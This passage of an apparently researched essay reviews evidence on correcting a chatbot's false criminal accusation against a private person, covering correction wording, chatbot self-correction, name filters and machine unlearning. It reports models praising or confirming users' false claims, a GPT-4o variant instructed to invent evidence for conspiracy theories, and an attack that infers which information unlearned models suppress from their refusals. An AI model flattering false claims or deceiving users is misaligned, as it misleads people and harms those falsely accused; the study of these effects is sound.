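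The articles themselves still reduced belief in the rumours, even a week later, in both the American and French samples. They worked much better on the Americans, who knew little about the candidates and had no stake in the election. Most people who look up a school treasurer would be more like the Americans, but parents who have already taken sides in a dispute about the school's money would be more like the French.

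Writers must also choose whether to begin with the true fact or the false claim. Fazio and colleagues didn't vary this, and their results on headlines are only indirect evidence that order matters little to someone who reads the whole correction. Order should matter more for people who stop after the first line. If Reed's notice opens with the accusation, those readers will see only the accusation. Opening with "Dana Reed has a clean record" avoids that and seems to have little downside for people who read on.

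### Six versions of the notice about Reed

Suppose someone has checked that Reed has no criminal record, and the company is choosing between six texts to show people who ask about Reed.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare denial | Dana Reed does not have a conviction for theft. |
| "No evidence" | There is no evidence that Dana Reed has a conviction for theft. |
| Hedged | Claims that Dana Reed has a conviction for theft may be inaccurate. |
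| Positive statement | Dana Reed has a clean criminal record. |
| Explanation of the error | This chatbot wrongly stated that Dana Reed has a conviction for theft. It had little information about Reed and generated a false answer. |
| Claim omitted | Dana Reed is the treasurer of the primary school. |

**Bare denial.** Parents who saw the accusation should think better of Reed after reading this, but probably not as well as they did before the accusation. The experiments on Swensen and on the man with the dog suggest that it could repair between a third and four fifths of the damage, depending on whether anything at the school still needs explaining. Some readers may forget the "not" over the following weeks. The effect on newcomers, who had not seen the accusation, is less certain than the fame of the Mafia headlines suggests. According to Mayo and colleagues, the effect of the denial headlines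 did not differ significantly from that of either the harmless or the incriminating headlines. The house experiment gives a separate reason to worry about what newcomers will remember after a week, but it doesn't show how much they would trust Reed.

None of these experiments compared "no evidence" with a plain denial. The phrase is weaker than a denial, since something can happen without leaving evidence, so a parent who believed the accusation has less reason to give it up. Readers who hadn't heard the accusation may wonder who went looking for evidence, and why. The phrase is appropriate until somebody checks Reed's record, because the company can't honestly say more before then, but afterwards it understates what they found.

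A hedged correction is probably the worst choice for parents who had not seen the accusation. They would first hear it with a mild warning attached, almost exactly as Baum and colleagues' participants did, and in that experiment the warning hardly helped the strangers who were accused. The harm might be smaller here, because the notice suggests the claim is false, whereas "allegedly" leaves the matter open. Parents who had already seen the accusation would learn only that it was doubtful. No study here tested whether a hedged correction repairs less of the damage than a firm one, though it is hard to see why it would repair more.

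The positive statement, "clean record", has no "not" for readers to forget, and it doesn't expose newcomers to the word "theft". They may still wonder why a chatbot is telling them about a treasurer's criminal record. A more natural fact, such as that auditors approve the accounts every year, would raise fewer questions and might improve their opinion of Reed. In Baum and colleagues' second experiment, good deeds raised strangers' likability from 3.29 to 3.79. Approved accounts may have less effect, because those deeds included resuscitating a tourist and most people expect a treasurer's accounts to be in order. The positive statement also doesn't tell parents who saw the accusation that the earlier answer was wrong. Some will make the connection, but Weil and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it.

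**Explaining the error** has the best evidence behind it for parents who saw the accusation. The notice includes a clear statement that the claim was false and gives them an innocent reason for having read it. Cohen's fictional politicians recovered well after refutations of this kind, but nobody tested the same refutations without the explanation, and in the warehouse-fire experiment it was uncertain whether adding an explanation worked better than a plain denial. Newcomers would learn of the accusation from this notice. The experiments with full fact-checks suggest that few of them would believe it, but don't show whether they would trust Reed less.

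Omitting the claim is safest for newcomers, who can't learn of the accusation from an answer that doesn't contain it. It offers very little to parents who saw the false answer. A parent who asks again and finds no mention of a conviction might conclude that the first answer was a mistake, or that somebody had it removed. None of these experiments tested which is more likely.

The best wording therefore differs between the two groups of readers. If the company can identify the accounts that received the false answer, it can send those accounts the explanation and give everyone else the answer that omits the claim. Neither message would reach a parent who heard about the "conviction" from another parent and never asked the chatbot.

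## Experiments in which a chatbot delivers the correction

In the wording experiments, researchers wrote each correction in advance, and everyone in a group read the same text. A chatbot writes a new correction in each conversation. It may hedge, compliment the user or bury the correction in a long answer, and it is sometimes correcting its own mistake.

Many people already ask chatbots whether a claim is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of such requests in English over about eight months of 2025, which found more than 1.5 million addressed to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. In experiments, chatbots that argued directly against a specific claim usually reduced belief in it, but hints and hedged statements often did not. These experiments used exam facts, health advice, political news and conspiracy theories, so they don't show how a chatbot's correction would affect Dana Reed's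 reputation.

### When the user brings the false claim

A parent who hears about Reed's "conviction" from another parent may mention it to a chatbot while asking for help with something else, such as a letter to the school. The chatbot then has to correct the parent as well as answer the request.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how language models respond to false statements in a user's request. The researchers made the statements from multiple-choice exam questions and put them into requests from a student who wanted search terms or a professor who wanted academic papers. Seven models answered in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers then sorted the phrases in which the models reacted to the false statement into four types.

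| Type of phrase | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | States directly that the claim is wrong | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | Hedges, or offers a better alternative | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | Compliments the claim | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the claim as at least partly right | "validates your finding" |

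The models pushed back on the false statement in 65.3% of their answers. In 29.4% of answers, they combined pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the praise or confirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its answers. Typically, fewer than half of the answers that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. The models pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. If that pattern holds for accusations, a parent who writes "the police told me" may get less pushback than one who writes "another parent told me".

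To test whether the phrasing matters to readers, the researchers recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements from 1 to 5, read a model's answer about each one, and then rated each statement again. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers asked people to pick the three best search terms from each answer. One group saw answers that only affirmed the statement, a second saw answers that affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, a third saw only indirect pushback, and a fourth saw explicit refutation.

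Only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statement among English and German speakers. After reading it, people called the statement inaccurate in 46.7% of English ratings and 43.8% of German ones, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect pushback alone. Even after explicit refutation, more than half of the ratings in each language were neutral or wrong.

Length is one likely reason. The models' answers to such requests averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of them contained pushback. However, the researchers had chosen answers in which the relevant phrases first appeared in the opening fifth, so people didn't need to read to the end to find them. People may have been concentrating on the search terms. The statements were also hard to judge, because the researchers used only ones that at least one model had failed to reject when asked directly.

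Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, belief fell significantly only after answers that first affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. Perhaps Chinese readers are more used to polite disagreement and notice it more easily. But the Chinese participants were also better educated on average, and they read different statements and answers. With only about 25 people for each type of answer in each language, the result could also be due to chance. It is a reason to test a notice about Reed separately in each language, but it is too weak to justify opening the Chinese version with an affirmation and disagreeing only indirectly.

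The researchers made the models object more often by starting each answer with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. For some models in English, this raised the rate of pushback to the rate seen when a user asked whether the statement was true. It also led to some objections to true statements.

Until someone has checked Reed's record, a model can't refute the accusation the way it could refute an exam statement. It can still say plainly what it did wrong, as in "My earlier answer was wrong to state this. I had no source for it." This is firmer than "I may have been mistaken".

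### When the chatbot made the mistake

If the chatbot accused Reed, the company could have the chatbot withdraw the claim or let someone else correct it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared the two approaches using false health advice. They recruited 120 people, and their statistics imply that about 102 were in the main analysis.

Each participant chatted with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and favourite dishes. Drew then made a false claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, a third received a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a webpage. All ratings in the table use seven-point scales.

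| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections lowered belief considerably. The differences between them were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that the three worked equally well. The data are consistent with Drew's correction lowering belief by anywhere from about 0.6 points less than the webpage to about 0.9 points more.

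Participants found Drew more credible when it corrected itself than when the correction came from outside. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but the experiment does not show this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake.

Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Most chatbots do not do this, and a parent who believed they did might not realise that the next parent could get the same accusation. One participant who instead read Dr. Kerry's correction decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

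When Drew made the correction, participants who reported telling Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The other two groups showed almost no such relationship. Sen and Lee infer that a social bond makes self-correction more effective, but they had only about 34 people in each group and considered eight possible predictors, so the finding needs to be replicated. It also has little bearing on a parent who asks a chatbot one question about a school treasurer.

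How a chatbot apologises may matter less than how explicitly it corrects the claim. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and then apologised to a fictional user. Participants could choose between a brief "I'm sorry", an apology that expressed sympathy, and one that explained the error. They generally preferred the explanation, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference to an academic article, which was the mistake most like an invented conviction.

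The study measured which apology people liked but not what they believed afterwards, and the mistake harmed nobody outside the conversation. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology, including that it reaches the victim. When a chatbot apologises to a parent for a false answer about Reed, the apology doesn't reach Reed.

### Arguing people into a belief and out again

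*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory, with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence, and raised belief by 13.6 points. Participants then read a warning that the chatbot might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. A fresh copy of GPT-4o received the whole conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and rebutted each false claim it found. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

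One participant first rated a theory about chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, at 49. The rating rose to 99 after the first conversation and dropped to 10 after the rebuttal. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the false arguments raised average belief by 11.9 points, and the correction then lowered it to 3.2 points below the starting level.

People who heard false arguments for a theory and then a detailed rebuttal ended up believing it less than they had at the start, but more than people who heard only the case against it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points among participants whose chatbot only argued against their theory. Those who heard the false arguments first ended up believing the theory about 6 points more than this group. In the second experiment, the gap was nearly 10 points.

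That comparison is imperfect because the two conversations against the theory had different instructions and only one came with a warning. Still, it suggests that some effect of the false arguments may have remained even though belief ended below its starting point. Reed is similarly interested in what readers would have thought if they had received only accurate information.

The researchers also measured belief immediately after the rebuttal, so their measurement leaves out any later fading. The election fact-checks that Coppock tested kept about two thirds of their effect after a week. If this rebuttal faded at the same rate and the false arguments didn't fade at all, belief would end the week about a point above its starting level. That is a pessimistic case, because the false arguments would probably fade as well.

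The chatbot also has less evidence to use in Reed's case. A model can explain that aircraft trails are largely condensed water because plenty has been written about them, but it has no comparable evidence about a private person. However, if the original answer gave a date, a court and a sum of money, a second model could point out that each was invented. A company that still has the conversation could arrange this, and the correction would tell the parent more than a general apology.

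Rebutting false statements doesn't deal with misleading true ones. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when it argued for them, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. A chatbot could mention that Reed handles cash and that treasurers at other schools have stolen money. Both claims might be true, so a correction would have to address the suspicion they create together.

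The fourth experiment used four newer models and measured what people would post on social media. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share of participants who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 percentage points. These were imaginary posts that the researchers had asked participants to write, so the real increase would probably be smaller. Such posts are welcome when the conspiracy theory is famous, but a parent who writes "Dana Reed is not a thief, whatever the chatbot told you" to help Reed would also introduce the accusation to readers who hadn't heard it.

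### What the chatbot's credibility means for Reed

A company would prefer the correction that leaves its chatbot looking trustworthy. That correction could help or hurt Reed, because a parent who trusts the chatbot is more likely to believe it when it withdraws the accusation, but also if it makes another one.

Costello and colleagues found across four experiments that people who trusted AI more at the start shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. People who used AI often shifted less. The false arguments also improved people's opinion of the chatbot, at least before the correction. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 after one argued against it.

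Even if the mistake makes people stop trusting the chatbot, this may not protect Reed much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested assistants with different records of accuracy. People noticed that the worst assistant was often wrong and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the most helpful. But on the final trial, the worst assistant persuaded people 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Participants also had trouble telling whether it was mistaken or following instructions to argue for wrong answers.

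Chatbots can also be persuasive when their fact-checks are wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans discuss political headlines with chatbots given left-leaning or right-leaning sources and instructions. The chatbots changed how much people trusted true and false headlines, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's or when its verdict was incorrect or inconclusive. A parent who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's story about Reed could therefore become more confident in the accusation if the second chatbot also gets it wrong.

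There is a realistic risk that the chatbot's correction will be wrong. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports that Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. *Fact-check?* reports 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 on 188 posts, but also that the professionals agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from posts that are hard to judge, but both of Grok's rates are low for verdicts that could affect someone's reputation.

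How a chatbot supports its correction can also affect its credibility. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared corrections from humans, AI and a combination of the two. For AI, relying on authority instead of evidence was associated with lower credibility. A chatbot correcting itself about Reed would do better to say that it had no source for the conviction than that its safety system had reviewed the answer.

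For Reed, it would be best if the company first stopped the model from repeating the accusation and then had the chatbot correct itself. The parent's continued trust in the chatbot would then do less harm. If the model might still repeat the accusation, there is a case for an outside correction, because in Sen and Lee's experiment it lowered belief about as much as the chatbot's own correction and left people more sceptical of the chatbot. But it should go only to people who saw the false answer.

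### Readers who already suspect something

A parent who has long disliked Reed may want a reason to dismiss the correction. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with gun control. Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. They then read a correction, supposedly from an automated fact-checker, stating that gun ownership hadn't changed.

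In the first study, 302 people estimated, on average, that such a system would be right about 70% of the time, but individual estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, people who favoured gun control still believed the claim more than people who opposed gun control did.

In the second study, 1,072 people were told that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. People believed the false claim less when they thought the system was more accurate, and their politics made less difference. For each point further towards gun control on a seven-point scale, people's remaining belief (measured from −3 to 3) was 0.43 points higher with the less accurate system and 0.28 points higher with the more accurate one. So even when told the system was 97% accurate, people held on to the claim more if it suited their politics.

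Neither study had a group that saw no correction, so neither shows how much the fact-check reduced belief overall. Amaddio and colleagues point to earlier data from their laboratory in which attitudes to gun control predicted belief more strongly when people saw no correction. This suggests that the automated fact-check helped even people inclined to believe the claim, though the comparison is between separate samples.

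If the company tells parents that its chatbot is right 97% of the time, they may accept the chatbot's correction more readily, but they also have more reason to believe its original accusation. Evidence about how the chatbot got this answer wrong would avoid that problem.

Correcting one false claim also doesn't teach people to recognise others. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), Rani, Danry and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged some new items alone.

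The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, but their accuracy on the new items they judged afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to spot fakes. Before the study, the researchers had removed the items that their system misclassified, so people were learning from a chatbot that was unusually likely to be right.

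It is less certain that using the chatbot made people worse at the task, because no comparison group did the same tasks without a chatbot and people may have been tired by the end of each session. Accuracy at the start of the sessions, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that the conversations did not build a lasting skill. A parent who accepts a correction about Reed may be just as ready to believe a false answer about the head teacher next month.

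### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in ways that affect how well their results apply to Reed.

| Subject | Source of the false claim | Form of the correction | Main measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam facts | The user's request | A few phrases in a long answer | Accuracy rating of the claim | Right after each answer |
| Health advice | The chatbot | Evidence against one claim | Belief, and trust in the chatbot | Same session |
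| Conspiracy theories | A chatbot told to persuade | A warning, then a rebuttal of each false claim | Belief | Immediately |
| Gun ownership | Information about Kentucky | A short statement of the true figures | Belief, and views of the fact-checker | Same session |
| Political headlines | The news item | A verdict with reasons and sources | Trust in the headline | After each conversation |
| Real and fake news | The news item | A discussion of up to nine rounds | Ability to spot fakes | Three sessions over four weeks |

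Effects were weak in the exam study and strong in the conspiracy study, but the participants were doing very different things. Those choosing search terms had little reason to think about whether the statement was true. Those in the conspiracy study had just learned that a chatbot might have misled them, and then spent the whole conversation on what it got wrong. The purpose of He and colleagues' chatbots was also clear, because they opened with a verdict and kept nearly every answer under 300 words. A parent who objects to the accusation against Reed will probably read the reply carefully, but one who asks where to send the trip money may skim past a correction in the fourth paragraph.

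An accusation that the chatbot invented should be easier to correct than a rumour the user brought to it, although none of these studies compared the two directly. A user who repeats a rumour may have other reasons to believe it, such as a conversation with a friend, and the chatbot can only add its own view. When the chatbot invented the accusation, it can withdraw the only reason the user had to believe it.

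### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured what people think of a named person after a chatbot accuses that person and then withdraws the accusation. *AI Gossip* (2025) argues that chatbots' claims about people can damage reputations and lead to blacklisting. Its examples include the journalist Kevin Roose, whom a future employer might have hesitated to hire after asking a chatbot about him. The paper gives reasons to take the harm seriously, but it doesn't show how much of that harm a correction would repair.

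In the closest experiments, by Mickelberg and colleagues, the accusation against the fictional man called John and its retraction both came from his acquaintances. Replacing the acquaintances with a chatbot could change the result in either direction. People might dismiss an invented accusation more easily because they know chatbots make things up, or they might assume that a computer must have found the conviction in a record.

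To test this, researchers could use the four groups from the comparison described at the start, with a chatbot's answer as the accusation. In the corrected group, some people would see the chatbot correct itself and others would get a message from the company. The researchers would need far more people than Sen and Lee had. Judging by the precision of Mickelberg and colleagues' experiments, which had about 100 people per group, they would need roughly 420 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one after John's supposed affair. They would need to start with more if they also wanted to question people again a few weeks later.

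The same experiment could measure how the chatbot's credibility harms other people. After the correction, the chatbot would make a false claim about a second person, such as the school's caretaker. If people who had seen the chatbot correct itself believed the new claim more than people who had received the company's message, self-correction would have harmed the caretaker by preserving trust in the chatbot.

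## What blocked names, unlearning and republished corrections leave behind

Blocking Dana Reed's name or changing the model keeps the chatbot from repeating the accusation, but users may notice that it treats Reed differently from other people. In late 2024, users noticed such differences for several real people.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In November 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT couldn't finish an answer about anyone called David Mayer. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reported that the chatbot would start to answer, delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza caused it too.

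A name filter caused the errors, as Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) explained. The names caused no errors in the tools that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, provides for programmers. This suggests that OpenAI had added the filter to ChatGPT without changing the underlying model, so another app using that model might still have generated false claims about these people.

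OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed that block within days. The other five names still caused errors, and the company wouldn't discuss individual cases. Users and reporters tried to work out why those names were blocked, with mixed success.

| Name | What is on record | What people guessed |
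|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, an Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. | OpenAI kept its promise by blocking his name. |
| Jonathan Turley | He wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. | OpenAI blocked his name because of that complaint. |
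| Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer | He posted in 2023 about using European privacy law to delete ChatGPT's data on him. | OpenAI responded to a deletion request by blocking his name. |
| Jonathan Zittrain | He never asked for a block and didn't know the reason for it. | His writing about AI had something to do with it. |
| David Faber, a television news anchor | No known complaint. | He had made a deletion request. |
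| David Mayer | OpenAI said its tool had made a mistake. | The block concerned a late theatre professor, or a member of the Rothschild family, who denied asking for it. |

The link between a blocked name and a legal threat is strongest for Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after Hood threatened to sue. The post also dismisses Ars Technica's explanation of the list as speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them, but the lack of a dispute is weak evidence because OpenAI refuses to discuss individual cases.

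Of the six people whose names were blocked, only Hood and Turley were known to have been falsely accused by ChatGPT. Ars Technica also tested the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI over an invented claim of embezzlement, and it caused no error. A block was therefore an unreliable sign that someone had been linked to a scandal. Even so, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* lists all six under a title that begins "Names Linked to Defamation Lawsuits", although Turley had not sued and nobody had found any complaint from Zittrain or Faber.

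The filter led newspapers to mention bribery and harassment, although nothing in the filter itself referred to either. To explain why Hood and Turley might be on the list, reporters had to describe what ChatGPT had falsely claimed about them. The articles corrected the claims by making clear that they were false, but many readers had presumably never heard the accusations before.

*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that the late professor David Mayer had trouble with travel, banking and post for years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI never confirmed that ChatGPT's block on the name was connected to him, but the block brought his story back into the news a year after his death. His daughter thought he would almost have enjoyed the attention, because it vindicated his efforts to clear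 up the confusion.

Turley was less pleased, telling The New York Times that it was chilling to be "falsely named in such accounts and then effectively erased". In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) asked whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. The following April, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, found that his name still caused the error, while ChatGPT answered questions about Nina Jankowicz, a former government official he had often clashed with. The group saw this as censorship. To people who already admired Turley, the block may have made him look wronged rather than guilty. Reed has no such following, so people who notice a block have less reason to read it in Reed's favour.

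### How much a block gives away

Users can infer more from a block when blocks are rare. Suppose that in a country of ten million adults, a chatbot has falsely accused 100 people, and the company has blocked 50 of their names and, by mistake, the names of ten people the chatbot never accused. The chance that the chatbot has accused a given adult is 1 in 100,000. If that person's name triggers the blocking error, the chance rises to 50 in 60, or about 83%.

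The company could hide the 50 among other people. If it also blocked 10,000 names at random, the chance that a blocked name was one of the 50 would fall to about 0.5%, but the chatbot would stop discussing 10,000 people to protect 50. A rule that covers everyone in Reed's position would be better. If the chatbot never discusses any private individual's criminal record, users learn nothing about Reed when it refuses to discuss Reed's.

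Even with an 83% chance that the chatbot made an accusation, the user still doesn't know what the accusation was. In Turley's case, a web search would have revealed it, because he had written about it. A search for Reed would find nothing, but Reed is a treasurer, so people who have to guess the accusation will probably guess theft.

When OpenAI explained the Mayer error, its silence about the other names became more noticeable. If a company explains the innocent cases, readers can draw conclusions about the rest, so refusing to comment protects the people named only if the company does it every time.

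Filters also attract attention from people who have no interest in the person. ChatGPT stopped wherever a blocked name appeared, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used it to sort a class list. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could add a blocked name to its pages to stop ChatGPT from reading them. If the company blocked Reed's name, the parents most likely to discover the block might be those using the chatbot to write the school newsletter.

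### What unlearning should achieve

Unlearning is supposed to leave no noticeable trace. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the standard definition. The full training data is *D*, the part the developers want to remove is *F* (the "forget set"), and the rest is *R*. The obvious way to remove *F* is to discard the model and train a new one on *R*. Training is partly random, so doing this many times would produce a range of slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the changed model has the same probability distribution as those retrained models.

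This is rarely achievable for a large model, so researchers usually settle for approximate unlearning, where the two distributions only have to be close. One common version requires that, for every possible set of results *S*,

Pr[changed model gives a result in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retrained model gives a result in *S*] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are close to zero, even someone who tests the model can hardly tell whether it ever learned from *F*.

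A distinctive refusal fails this test badly. Suppose a retrained model would refuse to answer a question about Reed 2% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the changed model could refuse no more than about 2.2% of the time. If the company has trained it to refuse 95% of the time, ε must be at least 3.9, because 0.95 is 47.5 times 0.02. A parent could spot a difference that large by asking the model a few questions about other people at the school.

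Several popular methods produce refusals of this kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case a refusal over the original answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the original answer less likely. LUNAR redirects the model's internal activity on the chosen questions towards the patterns that accompany "I don't know".

By 2020, unlearning researchers had borrowed the term "Streisand effect" to describe how trying to make a model forget some examples can make those examples stand out in its behaviour. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) uses the term this way. This effect exists as soon as the model changes, whereas the usual Streisand effect requires publicity.

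Even perfect unlearning can leave a visible gap. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers from which developers had removed a whole category, such as one of the ten handwritten digits. They could infer the missing category from the changed model alone, without seeing the original. Someone who knew all ten digits could test the model on each one and notice that it failed on 7s. A model that had never seen a 7 would fail in the same way. By definition, unlearning should leave a model that resembles one that never learned the data, but such a model may itself surprise people. A chatbot that had never heard of a mayor who is often in the news would seem odd. Reed is better off, because people don't expect a chatbot to know much about a school treasurer.

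### Unlearning a claim that nobody wrote

Exact unlearning has a more basic problem in Reed's case. The model guessed, and the training data may contain nothing about a conviction to remove. The company could put every document that mentions Reed into the forget set, but the retrained model would have even less information about Reed and would have to guess even more. If Kalai and colleagues are right about why models invent facts, it could easily produce the same accusation.

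To prevent that, the company has to control what the model does when someone asks about Reed, which is a different task from deleting data. Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should stop calling both tasks unlearning. They would use the word only for removing the influence of specified data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data, and use words such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for the rest. A name filter wouldn't count as unlearning either, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

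Their main complaint is that many benchmarks treat a model as having forgotten something if its output no longer resembles the original answer. A model that refuses every question would get a perfect score, while a properly retrained one might score lower because it could still work out part of the answer from context. They also cite evidence that suppressed information often returns when users rephrase a question or ask in another language, or when developers train the model a little further.

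I think Reed cares only about whether the chatbot calls Reed a thief, not about the influence of training data, so refusal training is the more useful remedy, whatever researchers call it. But if the company tells Reed that its model has "unlearned" the claim, Reed may reasonably assume that no trace is left, when the company has trained the model to change the subject.

### What a refusal can reveal

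In September 2026, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues measured how much refusals reveal in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. They used DPO, NPO and LUNAR to suppress chosen information in three open models, then tried to recover it using only the models' written answers and questions whose answers they had not suppressed. The test sets included questions about invented authors (TOFU) and about relationships between pairs of entities (PISTOL).

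| Test set | Possible targets | Correct target identified | Suppressed questions recovered | Share of recovered questions that were really suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| TOFU | 223 | 100% | 87% | 58% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs | 100% | 95% | 66% |

These figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and method. A recovered question counted as correct if another language model judged that it had the same topic as a suppressed one, even if the wording differed. Between a third and two fifths of the recovered questions were false alarms. When the researchers suppressed two targets at once, the correct targets still ranked at the top of the list, but it was harder to tell how many there were. The share of targets they identified ranged from 83% to 100%.

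The results probably overstate how easily a stranger could find Reed in a commercial chatbot, though a parent who is already asking about Reed doesn't have to search. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the search covered at most a few hundred possibilities, always including the right one.

Au and colleagues distinguish content leakage, where a model still reveals the suppressed answer, from target leakage, where it reveals which information the developers wanted to suppress. Preventing one doesn't prevent the other. After NPO unlearning on the PISTOL questions, the models' output had no measurable overlap with the original answers, yet the researchers recovered 96% of the suppressed questions. In their example, a medical assistant that refuses to discuss one patient in connection with HIV treatment reveals the connection without confirming it.

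How much a refusal reveals about Reed depends on how broad it is. If the chatbot refuses every question about Reed, a user learns that the company has treated the name specially, but not why. If it refuses only questions about Reed's criminal convictions, the user also learns the subject of the accusation, though this narrower refusal is more helpful to someone who wants the treasurer's email address.

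LUNAR produced more precisely targeted refusals than the other two unlearning methods, DPO and NPO. The researchers recovered answers to 78% of the questions LUNAR had suppressed, compared with 97% for DPO and 94% for NPO. But 80% of the answers recovered from LUNAR were correct, compared with 59% for DPO and 53% for NPO.

In these tests, the developers were hiding an answer that was correct within the test set, so someone who noticed the refusal would be right to think a correct answer was being hidden. Reed has no conviction to hide, but a user who notices the refusal and reasons the same way will conclude that the company is hiding a real one, perhaps for legal reasons.

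Au and colleagues say that varying the wording of the refusals would probably not hide them. Refusing a wider range of questions makes the model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary between what it refuses and what it answers. The researchers suggest aiming for answers that an outsider can't tell apart from ordinary ones, though they did not build a defence that does this. For a private individual, the ordinary answer would be "I don't have reliable information about this person's criminal record," which is true for both Reed and the caretaker.

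### When a correction comes back

A company that publishes a notice about Reed also has to consider that other chatbots can pick it up. Many chatbots search the web and add the pages they find to the user's question before answering, which is called retrieval. Developers also copy web pages into the training data for later models.

A correction about a famous person is one page among thousands, but there may be only three pages about Reed: the school's staff list, the company's notice and a local newspaper's report of the error. A chatbot that retrieves all three gets two pages about the false theft claim. If a parent asks who the treasurer is, the answer might add that an AI system once falsely accused Reed of stealing. That would be accurate, but the parent would first learn of the accusation from its correction.

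Repeated rewriting could also change what the text claims. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this with four language models that wrote short articles about twelve facts over five rounds, using a mixture of correct and false accounts. From the third round, half of the articles drew on the models' own earlier articles, and the other half on more outside material instead. The last round had 96 articles of each kind.

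| Last-round articles that | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without explicitly rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |

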